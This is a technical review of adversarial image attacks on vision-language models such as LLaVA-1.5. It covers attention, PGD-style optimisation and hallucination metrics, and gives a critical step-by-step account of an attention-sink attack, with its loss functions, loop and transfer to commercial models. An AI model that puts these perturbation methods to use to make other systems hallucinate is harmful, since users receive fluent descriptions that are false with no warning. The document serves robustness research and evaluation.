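# Adversarial images against vision-language models: effects on attention, hallucination and dataset bias

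## How vision-language models read images, and how attacks, hallucination and bias are measured

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Given a photograph and a question, it returns text, such as a caption, a yes or no, or a paragraph of description. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misreads it. Much of the early research on adversarial images concerned classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes. Because a vision-language model can write any text, an altered picture may lead it to describe another scene, add a person who is not there, or produce a sentence that the attacker chose in advance. The text is still fluent, so the reader has no warning that it is wrong. Judging such an attack requires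 knowing how the model turns pixels into words and how researchers measure its errors.

### From pixels to words

Vision-language models typically consist of a vision encoder, a connection layer and a language model (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*). One example is LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that many attack papers use in their experiments.

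LLaVA-1.5 takes a picture of 336 by 336 pixels. Its vision encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, and which has 24 layers according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). CLIP divides the picture into a 24 by 24 grid of squares, each 14 pixels a side. Its layers mix information between the squares and produce a list of 1,024 numbers for each of the 576 squares. A small network, the projector, then converts each list to the length that the language model uses for words, which is 5,120 numbers in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. In the original LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix W, and *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes this step as H = W · Z, where Z is CLIP's output and H is the result. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a small multi-layer network for LLaVA-1.5.

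The 576 converted lists are the visual tokens. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that they go in front of the user's question and that the language model processes them just as it processes words. *OPERA* (2023), a paper on reducing hallucination, reports that InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 compress the picture into only 32 visual tokens, while LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra use hundreds.

Training connects the parts in two stages, which *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) summarises for LLaVA. The developers first train the projector on captioned pictures, then train the projector and language model together on questions and answers about pictures. The standard recipe keeps the CLIP encoder frozen, so many models use the same encoder and weights. A disturbance that distorts the encoder's output can therefore affect all of them.

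The language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the last step, the output head, where a matrix turns the final internal vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker. Greedy search picks the most probable token each time, beam search keeps a few partial sentences and returns the best one, and nucleus sampling draws at random from the most probable tokens. With any of these methods, a wrong word becomes part of the input for every later word, so a caption that mentions a dining table that is not there is likely to mention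 chairs next.

### Attention

Between input and output, each token gathers information from itself and the tokens before it. The mechanism is attention, and its formula is

attention = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V

Each token has a query vector (a row of Q), a key vector (a row of K) and a value vector (a row of V). The model takes the dot product of a token's query with the key of every token it can attend to, and divides each product by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, to get a score. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The model then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them up to get the token's attention output.

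Suppose a token can see three others: a visual token from the part of the picture that shows a cup, the word "the", and a comma. The products are 4, 2 and 0, and d is 4, so the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, their sum is 11.107, and the weights come to 0.665 for the cup, 0.245 for "the" and 0.090 for the comma. Now let a small change in the picture raise the comma's score from 0 to 3. The weights become 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The cup's own score has not moved at all, and yet it has lost nearly two thirds of its weight. Because the weights must sum to one, an attack can starve the image of attention without touching the image's own scores, simply by feeding something else. (A token that draws a large share while meaning little is an attention sink.)

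A real model repeats this calculation in every layer and in many parallel "heads" within each layer. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, and its heads behave differently. Yin and colleagues ran 3,000 samples through LLaVA-1.5 and found that the heads whose activity changed most between true and false answers were mainly in layer 30, while those that reacted most to noise in the image were mainly in layer 31. A reported drop in attention to the image therefore describes only the layers and heads measured, and measuring others might give a different figure. A high attention weight also does not prove influence, because it multiplies a value vector that may be close to zero.

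### Adversarial images as an optimisation problem

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial image for classifiers. If a classifier labels an image x correctly, a second image z is adversarial when the classifier mislabels z, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is still a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

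For a model that writes text, the attacker needs a quantity that tells how badly the answer is going. Malik and colleagues use the training loss itself. For a picture x, a prompt p and an answer y of several tokens, it is

L(x, p, y) = − Σ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens of y, x, p)

If the model gives the two tokens of a correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.33. If a perturbation δ to the image cuts the first probability to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.53. An untargeted attack looks for the δ that makes the loss on the correct answer as large as possible. A targeted attack picks another answer, such as "a dog on a beach", and makes the loss on that answer as small as possible. In both attacks, no value in the image may change by more than ε.

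This limit, the perturbation budget, is usually written as a fraction such as 8/255. Image files store each pixel as three brightness values (red, green and blue) from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. Such changes are hard to see, but a 336 by 336 pixel image has 338,688 values, and the attacker may change all of them, each in the direction that does the most damage.

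The standard method for finding those directions is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the reference attack. One round of the untargeted version works as follows.

1. Gradient: run the model on the current picture and compute, for every pixel value, how the loss would respond to a small increase.
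2. Sign: keep only the direction, +1 or −1, and throw away the size. When the budget limits each value separately, moving all of them by the same amount is the fastest way to raise the loss.
3. Step: add a small fixed amount α in that direction to every value.
4. Clip: if a value has moved more than ε from the original, or has left the valid range, set it back to the nearest permitted value.

If a pixel's red value is 100, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2, then four steps with a positive gradient raise the value to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would raise it to 110, so clipping returns it to 108. A value that starts at 250 can rise only to 255, the maximum. A targeted attack steps against the gradient to lower the loss on the chosen answer. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

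PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest-loss picture within the budget, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height, and the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. However, they tested small networks for handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, and their conjecture applies to PGD that is set up well.

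Croce and Hein traced many inflated claims of robustness to a badly chosen fixed step size and to losses whose gradient vanishes when the model is very confident. To fix the step size problem, they proposed Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. It halves the step size and restarts from the best picture so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving while the step size stayed the same. With the ordinary classification loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 defended classifiers, but the average gain was small. On average, the models still labelled 54.0% of pictures correctly under APGD, compared with 54.8% under the PGD variant that was most often the strongest. Combining APGD with other attacks in a package called AutoAttack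 made a larger difference, pushing accuracy more than 10 points below the published figure for 13 models. Holding up against plain PGD is therefore fairly weak evidence that a defence works.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack has access to the model's weights, which are needed to compute a gradient. A black-box attack lacks that access, so attackers commonly make the image on a surrogate, an open model they can run, and then submit it to the target. If the image also fools the target, it transfers. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes such an attacker, who has full access to an open model and targets commercial systems that accept uploaded images.

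White-box results show how much damage an attack can do, while transfer results are closer to what an outsider could do to a commercial product. Papers don't always use these terms the same way, though. Malik and colleagues call one of their settings black-box because the attacker does not know which random transformations the user applies to the image before it reaches the model. But that attacker has the model's weights and gradients, and so knows far more than one who has only a surrogate model.

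An attacker can also use a loss based on attention weights or the encoder's output rather than the answer, which removes the need for a target sentence. Success is then harder to define. A large change inside the model may not lead to a false statement, so evaluators have to check the text itself.

### Counting hallucinations

A hallucination is a part of the answer that the picture does not support. Huang and colleagues distinguish invented objects, wrong attributes (calling a red car blue) and wrong relations (saying a cup is on a plate when it is beside it). Common measures cover some of these types better than others.

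CHAIR is the oldest of them and covers objects only. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in two versions:

CHAIR-i (instance) = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-s (sentence) = sentences with an invented object / all sentences

The paper that introduced CHAIR gives the example of a caption about a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, for a picture without a bench. One of the three objects in the caption is invented, so CHAIR-i is 0.33. The caption's only sentence contains an invented object, so CHAIR-s is 1.00. CHAIR checks for 80 kinds of object from MSCOCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and uses a list of synonyms to catch different wordings. It counts an object as present in the picture if either the labels or the human captions mention it, because relying on one source alone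 produced false alarms.

In 2018 a caption was one sentence. Models now write paragraphs, and papers such as *SDCD* (Xia, Wang and Li, 2026) compute CHAIR-s over whole captions, so one invented object in ten sentences counts the entire caption as hallucinated. Longer captions therefore tend to have higher scores. In the tests of *OPERA*, 20.6% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained an invented object when the limit was 64 tokens, and 45.0% when it was 512, with greedy search in both cases. The wording of the prompt also affects the score. When Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked the original LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", CHAIR-s rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. An attack that only makes a model write more could therefore look like an attack that makes it hallucinate.

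Li and colleagues proposed POPE to avoid this. It consists only of yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", with three about present objects and three about absent ones for each picture. The absent objects come from one of three lists. The random list draws from all absent objects, the popular list takes the most frequent objects in the collection, and the "adversarial" list takes objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture. (Here "adversarial" refers to the difficulty of the questions; the pictures are unaltered.) Each list comes with 500 pictures and 3,000 questions. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the full benchmark, which repeats this on three image collections for a total of 27,000 questions. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*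 (2026) still uses the same three lists.

Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no answers that are correct. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects to which the model says "yes". F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a model is asked about three objects that are in a picture and three that are not, and says "yes" to all three present objects and one absent one, its accuracy is 5/6 (83.3%), its precision 3/4 (75%), its recall 3/3 (100%) and its F1 85.7%.

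A model that answers "yes" to all 3,000 questions gets the 1,500 about present objects right and the other 1,500 wrong. Its accuracy is 50%, its precision 50% and its recall 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. Some real models come close to this. MultiModal-GPT had an accuracy of 50.00 and an F1 of 66.67 on both the popular and adversarial lists, and the original LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions, for an F1 of 66.98. A model that always answers "no" also has an accuracy of 50%, but its F1 is zero. An attack that only switches a model from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" can therefore cut F1 from 66.7% to zero without changing accuracy, so interpreting any POPE result requires the share of "yes" answers. Yin and colleagues report 81.4% accuracy, 88.0% precision and 72.8% recall for an unattacked LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO. This means the model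 misses about 27% of present objects and wrongly answers "yes" for about 10% of absent ones, so most of its errors are wrong "no" answers.

Neither CHAIR nor POPE detects wrong colours or positions, so researchers use a second language model to judge the text for such errors. Wang and colleagues, like *OPERA* before them, give GPT-4 human descriptions of the regions of the picture and have it mark each sentence of the answer as correct, hallucinated or impossible to judge. The hallucinated-sentence ratio (HSR) is the share of sentences marked as hallucinated, and the hallucinated-word ratio (HWR) is the share of words that are in those sentences, each averaged over many pictures. If an answer has five sentences and 80 words, and GPT-4 marks two sentences totalling 36 words as hallucinated, HSR is 40% and HWR is 45%.

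GPT-4 judges answers against annotators' descriptions rather than the picture itself, so it can count a real object as hallucinated if no annotator wrote it down. Wang and colleagues had two human experts mark the same answers. On unaltered pictures, the experts' HSR for LLaVA-1.5 was 42.4% and GPT-4's was 45.2%; for MiniGPT-4, the experts' was 49.3% and GPT-4's was 54.4%. GPT-4's rate was modestly higher in both cases. The decoding method has a larger effect. For LLaVA-1.5 on unaltered pictures, HSR is 45.2% with greedy search and 59.6% with beam search. HSRs are therefore mainly comparable within one setting, which matters when interpreting an attack that adds three or four points.

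### Three meanings of dataset bias, and the language prior

Papers on hallucination often say that a model falls back on "dataset bias", by which they may mean quite different things.

Dataset bias can mean that a model over-names objects that are frequent in its training data. In Li and colleagues' tests of four models, the ten most frequent objects in MSCOCO made up 42% to 55% of the objects invented per picture. If invented objects were spread evenly across the 80 categories, those ten would make up 12.5%. Dataset bias can also mean that the model over-names objects that usually appear together, such as a keyboard and a mouse beside a laptop. In pictures with a dining table, the ten objects that most often accompany dining tables made up 56% to 66% of the invented objects. The two tendencies are hard to separate because frequent objects also appear alongside many others. Both results are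 correlations, since Li and colleagues did not retrain a model on different data to see whether the invented objects changed.

Xia and colleagues point out that POPE's popular and adversarial lists correspond to these two tendencies. InstructBLIP's scores show how strong they can be. The model recognised about 93% to 94% of the objects that were present, whichever list the absent ones came from. But its accuracy implies that it wrongly said "yes" to about 16% of random absent objects, 31% of frequent ones and 45% of those that usually appear with the objects in the picture.

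Dataset bias can also mean social stereotypes, as when a model takes a woman in a white coat for a nurse and a man in the same coat for a doctor. CHAIR and POPE don't measure this. Their object list has a single category for people, and CHAIR's synonym table maps words like "player" to "person", so a wrong guess about someone's job or gender doesn't change the score. Evidence that an attack makes a model hallucinate more objects is therefore not evidence about stereotyping, which needs a separate test.

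The language prior is what the language model would predict from the text alone, without the picture. Wang and colleagues distinguish it from the statistics of the image data and give the example of bananas, which a language model associates with yellow more readily than with green. To measure the language prior, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which of the two shared the captioning model's errors. The caption for a picture of a plate of food ended in "broccoli and a fork". The picture-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text-only model ranked "fork" first, so the fork probably came from the preceding words rather than the picture.

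Forks and plates also often appear together in photographs, so an invented fork beside a plate can fit both explanations. Telling them apart requires comparing the model's answer with the training data and with its text-only answer. Xia and colleagues tried to isolate a visual source of error by cutting pictures into patches and shuffling them, which destroys shapes but keeps textures. Across 1,000 pictures, shuffling sharply lowered the score for "yes" when the object was present. When the object was absent, shuffling raised the "yes" score, on average to above the score for "no". They conclude that local textures, such as a pillow that looks like cat fur, lead the model to report objects that aren't there. But the scores could also have moved towards the middle in both cases because a scrambled picture gives the model less information.

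## An attack on attention sinks: how it works

Wang and colleagues from Fudan University and Alibaba presented *Mirage in the Eyes* at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. Their attack alters a picture so that attention sinks form in the model's answer, on the theory that sinks lead to hallucination. The attacker doesn't have to write a target sentence or know the correct answer. In most tests the attack raised hallucination by a few percentage points. This does not prove that the sinks caused the increase, and studies of unattacked models give several reasons to doubt that they did.

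### Sinks in the middle of an answer

An attention map is a square grid with a row for each token and a column for each token it could draw on. Brighter cells mean larger weights. A sink appears as a bright vertical stripe because nearly all later tokens give it a large weight. Researchers first saw these stripes in text-only language models, where the first token gets heavy attention although it carries little meaning. *SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that each token's weights must sum to one, so any surplus attention has to go to some token, and the first token is always available.

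*OPERA* reported the same stripes partway through the answers of vision-language models, often on full stops and quotation marks. Its method finds them by taking a window of recently generated tokens and, for each column, multiplying the weights that later tokens give it. A single low weight shrinks the product, so a high score means that all the later tokens in the window attended to that column. The stripe becomes visible only several tokens after the sink. Hallucinations often began within ten tokens of a sink, so one may have started by then.

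Wang and colleagues found that up to 73.5% of the sink tokens in LLaVA-1.5's answers were non-content tokens, such as punctuation marks and articles. These are common in any English text, so the figure would be more informative beside their share of all tokens. They then compared the text before and after each sink using CLIPScore, which encodes a picture and a sentence with CLIP and takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles). The average score was markedly lower after the sink, so the later text had less to do with the picture.

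### Answers in two parts

Wang and colleagues trace this drop to the training data. Many models learn to hold conversations from LLaVA-Instruct-150k, a collection of questions about photographs with answers that GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates. The answers tend to start with what is in the picture and then drift away from it. One describes children working on laptops in a classroom and ends with a remark about a modern learning environment. In another, GPT-4 wrote that some zebras are in an enclosure because they live in a zoo, then discussed the role of zoos in education and conservation. In a second collection, ALLaVA-4V, an answer about a red muscle car at an exhibition moves on to the accessories on display and the wording of a banner. In both collections, CLIPScore falls significantly after the first few sentences.

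Models trained on such answers learn to write in the same two parts. When Wang and colleagues asked models for detailed descriptions of new photographs, CLIPScore again fell from sentence to sentence, whether the models used greedy search, beam search or nucleus sampling. MiniGPT-4 also showed the drop after sinks, although it was trained on different data.

In their account, the sink marks the transition between the two parts. By the time the model reaches the second part, the visual tokens are far back in the sequence. The model gathers a summary of the picture and the question into a token with little meaning of its own, and later tokens draw on that summary instead of the picture. One token cannot hold everything in a photograph, so details go missing and the model fills them in wrongly. In support, Wang and colleagues found that the internal states of sink tokens are more similar to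 the average state of the input than those of other generated tokens. They present the rest, including the idea that training teaches models to store misleading summaries, as hypothesis and speculation.

The argument is weakened by its reliance on CLIPScore, which measures relevance rather than truth. A sentence about the modern atmosphere of a classroom may score low without being false. Wang and colleagues did not run a direct test, such as training a model on answers that stop after the description and checking whether both the sinks and the hallucinations become rarer.

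### The two losses and the loop

The attacker needs a surrogate model with open weights, a picture and a prompt such as a request for a detailed description. The attack first has to decide which token in the answer to turn into a sink. It takes the internal states of one layer and averages those of all visual tokens and prompt tokens into a single vector h̄. It then computes, for each generated token i with state hᵢ,

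sᵢ = cos(hᵢ, h̄)

and picks the token with the highest sᵢ. This follows from the observation that natural sinks resemble the average input.

The attention loss pushes later tokens to attend to the chosen token:

L_attn = CE(A′, idx)

Here idx is the position of the chosen token, A′ contains the rows of the attention map from that position onwards, and CE is cross-entropy. For each row, cross-entropy is −log of the weight on the chosen token. If three later tokens attend to it with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the terms are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.92, which average 1.61. If the weights rise to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the average falls to 0.54. Minimising this loss therefore increases the weights on the chosen token, which appear as the bright stripe in the attention map.

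The embedding loss makes the chosen token more like the average input, up to a point:

L_emb = max(0, σ − s_idx)

With a threshold σ of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.45, the loss is 0.15. Once the similarity reaches 0.6, the loss is zero and no longer drives the similarity up. (These numbers are illustrative; the researchers set σ for each model from the sinks they observed in it.) The threshold is meant to make the token absorb only part of the input, which the researchers expect to mislead the model. But the formula rewards similarity to the true input and has no term for misleading content, so whether the resulting summary is wrong depends on the model.

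The attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

L_attn + α · L_emb

while keeping δ within the budget ε. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and tried budgets of 2/255, 5/255 and 8/255. The search is a variant of PGD with 30 rounds:

1. Answer: run the surrogate on the current picture and let it write a full answer.
2. Read: collect the states and attention weights of the chosen layer.
3. Choose: find the generated token most similar to the average input.
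4. Update: take one PGD step that lowers the combined loss.

Unlike PGD attacks that use a fixed answer, this attack has the model answer again at the start of each round. Picking a word is not a smooth operation, so the gradient can pass only through the states and weights of the text the model has already written. When the model answers again in the next round, new words appear and the chosen token can change. In practice, the sentences keep a similar structure between rounds, so the attack tends to target the same token for several rounds before moving on.

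The attack needs neither a target sentence nor a correct answer, because both losses use only quantities that the model produces while answering. It can therefore run on any picture and prompt. However, the attacker cannot choose what the model will invent, or make sure that it invents anything.

Wang and colleagues describe the layer they use as middle or intermediate, but their settings leave only one layer after it in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, and only two in Shikra and MiniGPT-4. A stripe that late has little processing left to influence. But the attack produces the stripe by changing pixels, and those changes pass through the vision encoder and every earlier layer.

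### The breakfast table

In one example, LLaVA-1.5 is given a photograph of a man having breakfast. After the first step of the attack, the model describes a man at a dining table with a bowl of cereal. The sink is the word "items", in a phrase about food on the table, and the model then mentions a cup that isn't there. At step 3, the sink is "is", and the model describes the man as holding a spoon. At step 10, the sink is "hand", and the model describes him as holding a bowl in his hand.

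By step 18 the sink has moved to a punctuation mark (a comma in the paper's text, a full stop in its figure). The man has become a woman holding a box of cereal. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their analysis, because the sink moves from meaningful words to punctuation while the errors get worse. When they gave the finished picture to InstructBLIP, its description kept the man but added rows of chairs along the walls.

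The word order in these answers is a problem for that reading. A token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so a sink can affect only what comes after it. At step 18, "woman" is the fifth word of the answer and comes before any comma or full stop, so punctuation cannot have caused that mistake. The same is true at step 10, where "hand" is the last word of the false phrase. Only the invented cup at step 1 comes after the sink. In the other two cases, the altered pixels must have changed the answer in some other way, probably by distorting the visual tokens.

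### Do sinks cause hallucination or accompany it?

A few sentences from one picture can't settle the matter, and the broader evidence for a link is also largely correlational. *OPERA* split long answers about 5,000 MSCOCO pictures at their sinks and computed CHAIR for each piece. The score rose with the number of preceding sinks. But pieces with more sinks before them come later in the answer, so they also have more text before them and are further from the picture. Any of these differences could explain the rise.

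Shukla and Kira report that 88.4% of hallucination errors came within five tokens after a sink. However, their method identifies sinks from a list of punctuation marks and connecting words such as "and" and "or", without checking how much attention each one gets. Such tokens are common, and if one occurs every ten tokens, half of all errors would fall within five tokens after one by chance. Captions also list objects, as in "a cup, a fork and a spoon", where most nouns come just after a comma or an "and". The 88.4% may still be higher than chance, but we can't tell by how much without the same figure for objects that really are in the picture.

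*KVSmooth* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a token becomes a sink when it spreads its attention evenly over everything before it. Its state would then be close to the average of the text so far and at a small angle to most other states, so later tokens would give it high attention. This would explain why sinks resemble the average input, as Wang and colleagues found. Jiang and colleagues also tracked the scores of objects while a model captioned 200 pictures. As the caption grew, the scores of real objects fell and those of hallucinated objects rose. Hallucinated objects also tended to rank higher when attention was more even, but the correlation was weak.

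They then intervened. Their method blends the key and value vectors of each new token with those of the token before,

new vector = (1 − λ) · current + λ · previous

and uses a larger λ for tokens with more even attention. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 41.8% to 18.2%, and F1 rose slightly, from 77.5 to 79.2, so the model wasn't simply naming fewer objects. This is better evidence than a correlation. But the method smooths all tokens to some degree, and part of the gain may come from steadier text in general and not from weaker sinks.

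### Sinks among the visual tokens

Sinks also form inside the picture. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that LLaVA-1.5 gives high attention to the same few visual tokens whatever word it is processing. These tokens mostly come from uninformative background. They can be recognised by extreme values in two entries of their internal state, numbers 1415 and 2533. The first token of the text has extreme values in the same two entries. Blocking attention to these visual sinks hardly changed performance, while blocking the same number of random visual tokens caused a large drop.

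In heads that focus on the image, Kang and colleagues took 60% of the attention weight on sinks and shared it among the other visual tokens. For LLaVA-1.5, this large shift in attention brought small gains. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 45.0% to 43.2%, and POPE accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they applied the shift to all heads, the model could no longer produce usable answers.

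Researchers disagree on what visual sinks do. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes them as drawing attention away from important objects. In *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026), for example, the ten most attended tokens in heads dominated by sinks were all background, and the token that mattered got a tenth as much attention. Meaningful regions began to show once the researchers removed the top two to six tokens.

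In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that visual sinks in ten recent models are tokens whose key vectors point in the same direction as the key of the main text sink. When they wrote that direction into eight random visual tokens, those tokens took 91% to 97% of the attention within the image, so the direction is enough to create a sink. Removing it from the natural sinks sent their attention back to the text sink rather than to the object in question. In the four models that had clear sinks and used full attention in every layer, accuracy changed by at most three points.

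This is because the sinks in these four models had small value vectors. They held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output. Forcing the freed attention onto the image raised attention to the object by up to 2.6 times but did not change accuracy. In Gemma-4, removing the sinks did change the output. Most of its layers attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, which often excludes the text sink, and visual tokens take over its role. The value vectors of these visual tokens are of ordinary size.

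These tests used questions about small details in large pictures, not long captions, and the sinks were in the picture, not in the generated text, so the results don't show that a sink at a comma in a caption is harmless. They do show that a model can have prominent sinks in its attention map and give nearly the same answers without them, so an attack that produces a stripe in the map has not necessarily changed what the model says. *Vision-Language Introspection* (2026) reports a similar result. Adding an explicit filter for sinks to its method of reducing hallucination made a negligible difference on POPE and a second benchmark.

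### Too little attention to the picture, or to the question

Other studies measure how much attention the picture receives as a whole. In *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-1.5 caption 2,000 pictures and collected 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object words. For each word, they added up the attention to all visual tokens in layers 5 to 18, where the model gathers information from the picture. Real objects had significantly higher totals. Used as a detector, this total reached an AUROC of 74%, meaning that a randomly chosen real object has a higher total than a randomly chosen hallucinated one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

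The heads also varied more in what they attended to when the object was hallucinated. When the researchers adjusted attention in the middle layers by combining information across heads, the share of captions with an invented object fell by up to 24.1 points on average, which suggests that attention in these layers affects hallucination. Another paper called *SAGE* (2026), unrelated to Shukla and Kira's, reports that early and late layers tend to attend to the same image regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers still changes with it. Wang and colleagues' attack applies its losses near the end of the network, well past the layers where these studies find the strongest link with hallucination.

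Models may also go wrong by neglecting the user's text, not just the picture. Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Modality Bias in LVLMs*, measured attention to both in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat. The models attended mostly to the text and too little to the picture when they gave wrong yes/no answers, but mostly to the picture and little to the instruction when they invented objects in captions. Their remedy therefore raises attention to the text in captioning and to the picture in yes/no questions.

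This is compatible with the finding that hallucinated objects get less attention to the picture, because the two studies make different comparisons. Jiang and colleagues compared attention to the picture for hallucinated and real words, while Zheng and Zhang compared attention to the picture and to the text for hallucinated words only. A hallucinated word can draw less on the picture than a real word does and still draw more on it than on the instruction. LLaVA-1.5 might show that imbalance for correct words too, because the picture takes up 576 tokens and the prompt is only a dozen words.

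Hallucination depends on the content of the visual tokens as well as on how much attention they get. *Focus Matters* (Kim, Yoon and Kong, 2026) tested this in the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5, in the layers where attention is most concentrated. The researchers took the quarter of visual tokens that received the least attention and replaced their value vectors with the image's average. The share of captions with an invented object dropped from 45.0% to 30.8%, and F1 stayed at about 74. Doing the same to random tokens lowered the share only to 39.6%. After the low-attention values were replaced, the language model also gave the visual tokens more attention as it wrote, so attention may explain part of the drop. When the researchers instead amplified the contribution of the low-attention tokens fivefold, with the attention weights in those encoder layers fixed, the share rose to 57.6% and F1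 fell to 34.7. Disturbing the content of a few low-attention patches can therefore make a model invent objects, and an adversarial image disturbs the content of every patch.

The most direct test of Wang and colleagues' theory comes from their trial of a defence that ends an answer before the first sink appears. If sinks caused the extra hallucination, the attack should lose most of its effect on these shortened answers. Instead, its effect was larger. For InstructBLIP with greedy search, an attack with a budget of 8/255 raised the share of hallucinated words from 77.3% to 78.1% in full answers and from 52.6% to 70.0% in shortened ones. For MiniGPT-4, the share rose by 3.4 points in full answers and 6.2 in shortened ones.

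The unattacked InstructBLIP figures fit the idea that text after a sink is less reliable, since stopping early cut the share from 77.3% to 52.6%, though for MiniGPT-4 it fell only from 56.0% to 53.7%. But unless the detector missed many sinks, most of what the attack added to InstructBLIP's answers came before the sinks. A fair test of whether sinks matter to the attack would compare it with an equally strong attack that either draws attention to an arbitrary word or distorts the visual tokens without targeting attention. Wang and colleagues compared it only with unoptimised random noise.

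## An attack on attention sinks: what it did to six models

Wang and colleagues tested their attack on four open models from 2023 (InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra) and two commercial models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash). When the attacker had the open model's weights, the share of hallucinated sentences rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Random noise had no consistent effect, so noise alone does not explain the increase. The individual results vary a good deal, and the paper gives neither error bars nor the number of pictures.

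The pictures came from HalluBench, a subset of the annotated photo collection Visual Genome. The researchers asked every model to describe each picture in detail and used GPT-4 to judge the descriptions. They tested the open models at all three budgets with beam search, greedy search and nucleus sampling. A second task, OK-VQA, consists of questions about MSCOCO photographs that take some outside knowledge to answer.

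### Captions from the open models

The table shows the results with beam search. The second column gives the HSR on unaltered pictures, in percent, and the columns after it give the change in percentage points at each budget.

| Model | Unaltered | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 5/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Noise, 2/255 | Noise, 5/255 | Noise, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.91 | +2.01 | +5.50 | +3.88 | −2.57 | +0.36 | −2.00 |
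| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.62 | +0.64 | +2.74 | +5.45 | −2.25 | −0.50 | −2.23 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.13 | +3.29 | +2.89 | +6.46 | +5.22 | +2.98 | +0.57 |
| Shikra | 52.95 | +3.09 | +4.93 | +3.36 | +3.12 | −1.07 | −1.20 |

Before the attack, 53% to 63% of the models' sentences contained hallucinations. The attack raised each model's rate by at most about 5 to 6.5 points, or roughly one extra hallucinated sentence in every four or five captions. Some rises were larger with the other decoding methods. Shikra's rate rose from 45.7% to 56.0% with greedy search, and all four models' rates rose by 7 to 9 points with nucleus sampling at 8/255.

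HSR may understate the damage, because it counts a sentence once however many errors the sentence contains. If the first sentence of a caption already gets a colour wrong and the attack makes that sentence also describe a man as a woman, HSR stays the same.

The attack's effect on the number of hallucinated words is less clear. With beam search, LLaVA-1.5 wrote 79.1 hallucinated words per unaltered picture and 75.5 per attacked picture at 8/255, and the number also fell at the two smaller budgets. Its captions shrank from 116 words to 104 at 8/255, so the share of hallucinated words could rise while their number fell. At 2/255 even the share fell, by 3.5 points. The drop in number seems peculiar to beam search, because with greedy search and nucleus sampling the model wrote about seven more hallucinated words per picture at 8/255, in captions of nearly the same length. Wang and colleagues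 highlight a rate of 75.74% hallucinated words, which LLaVA-1.5 reached at 5/255 with beam search, but its rate on unaltered pictures was already 71.68%.

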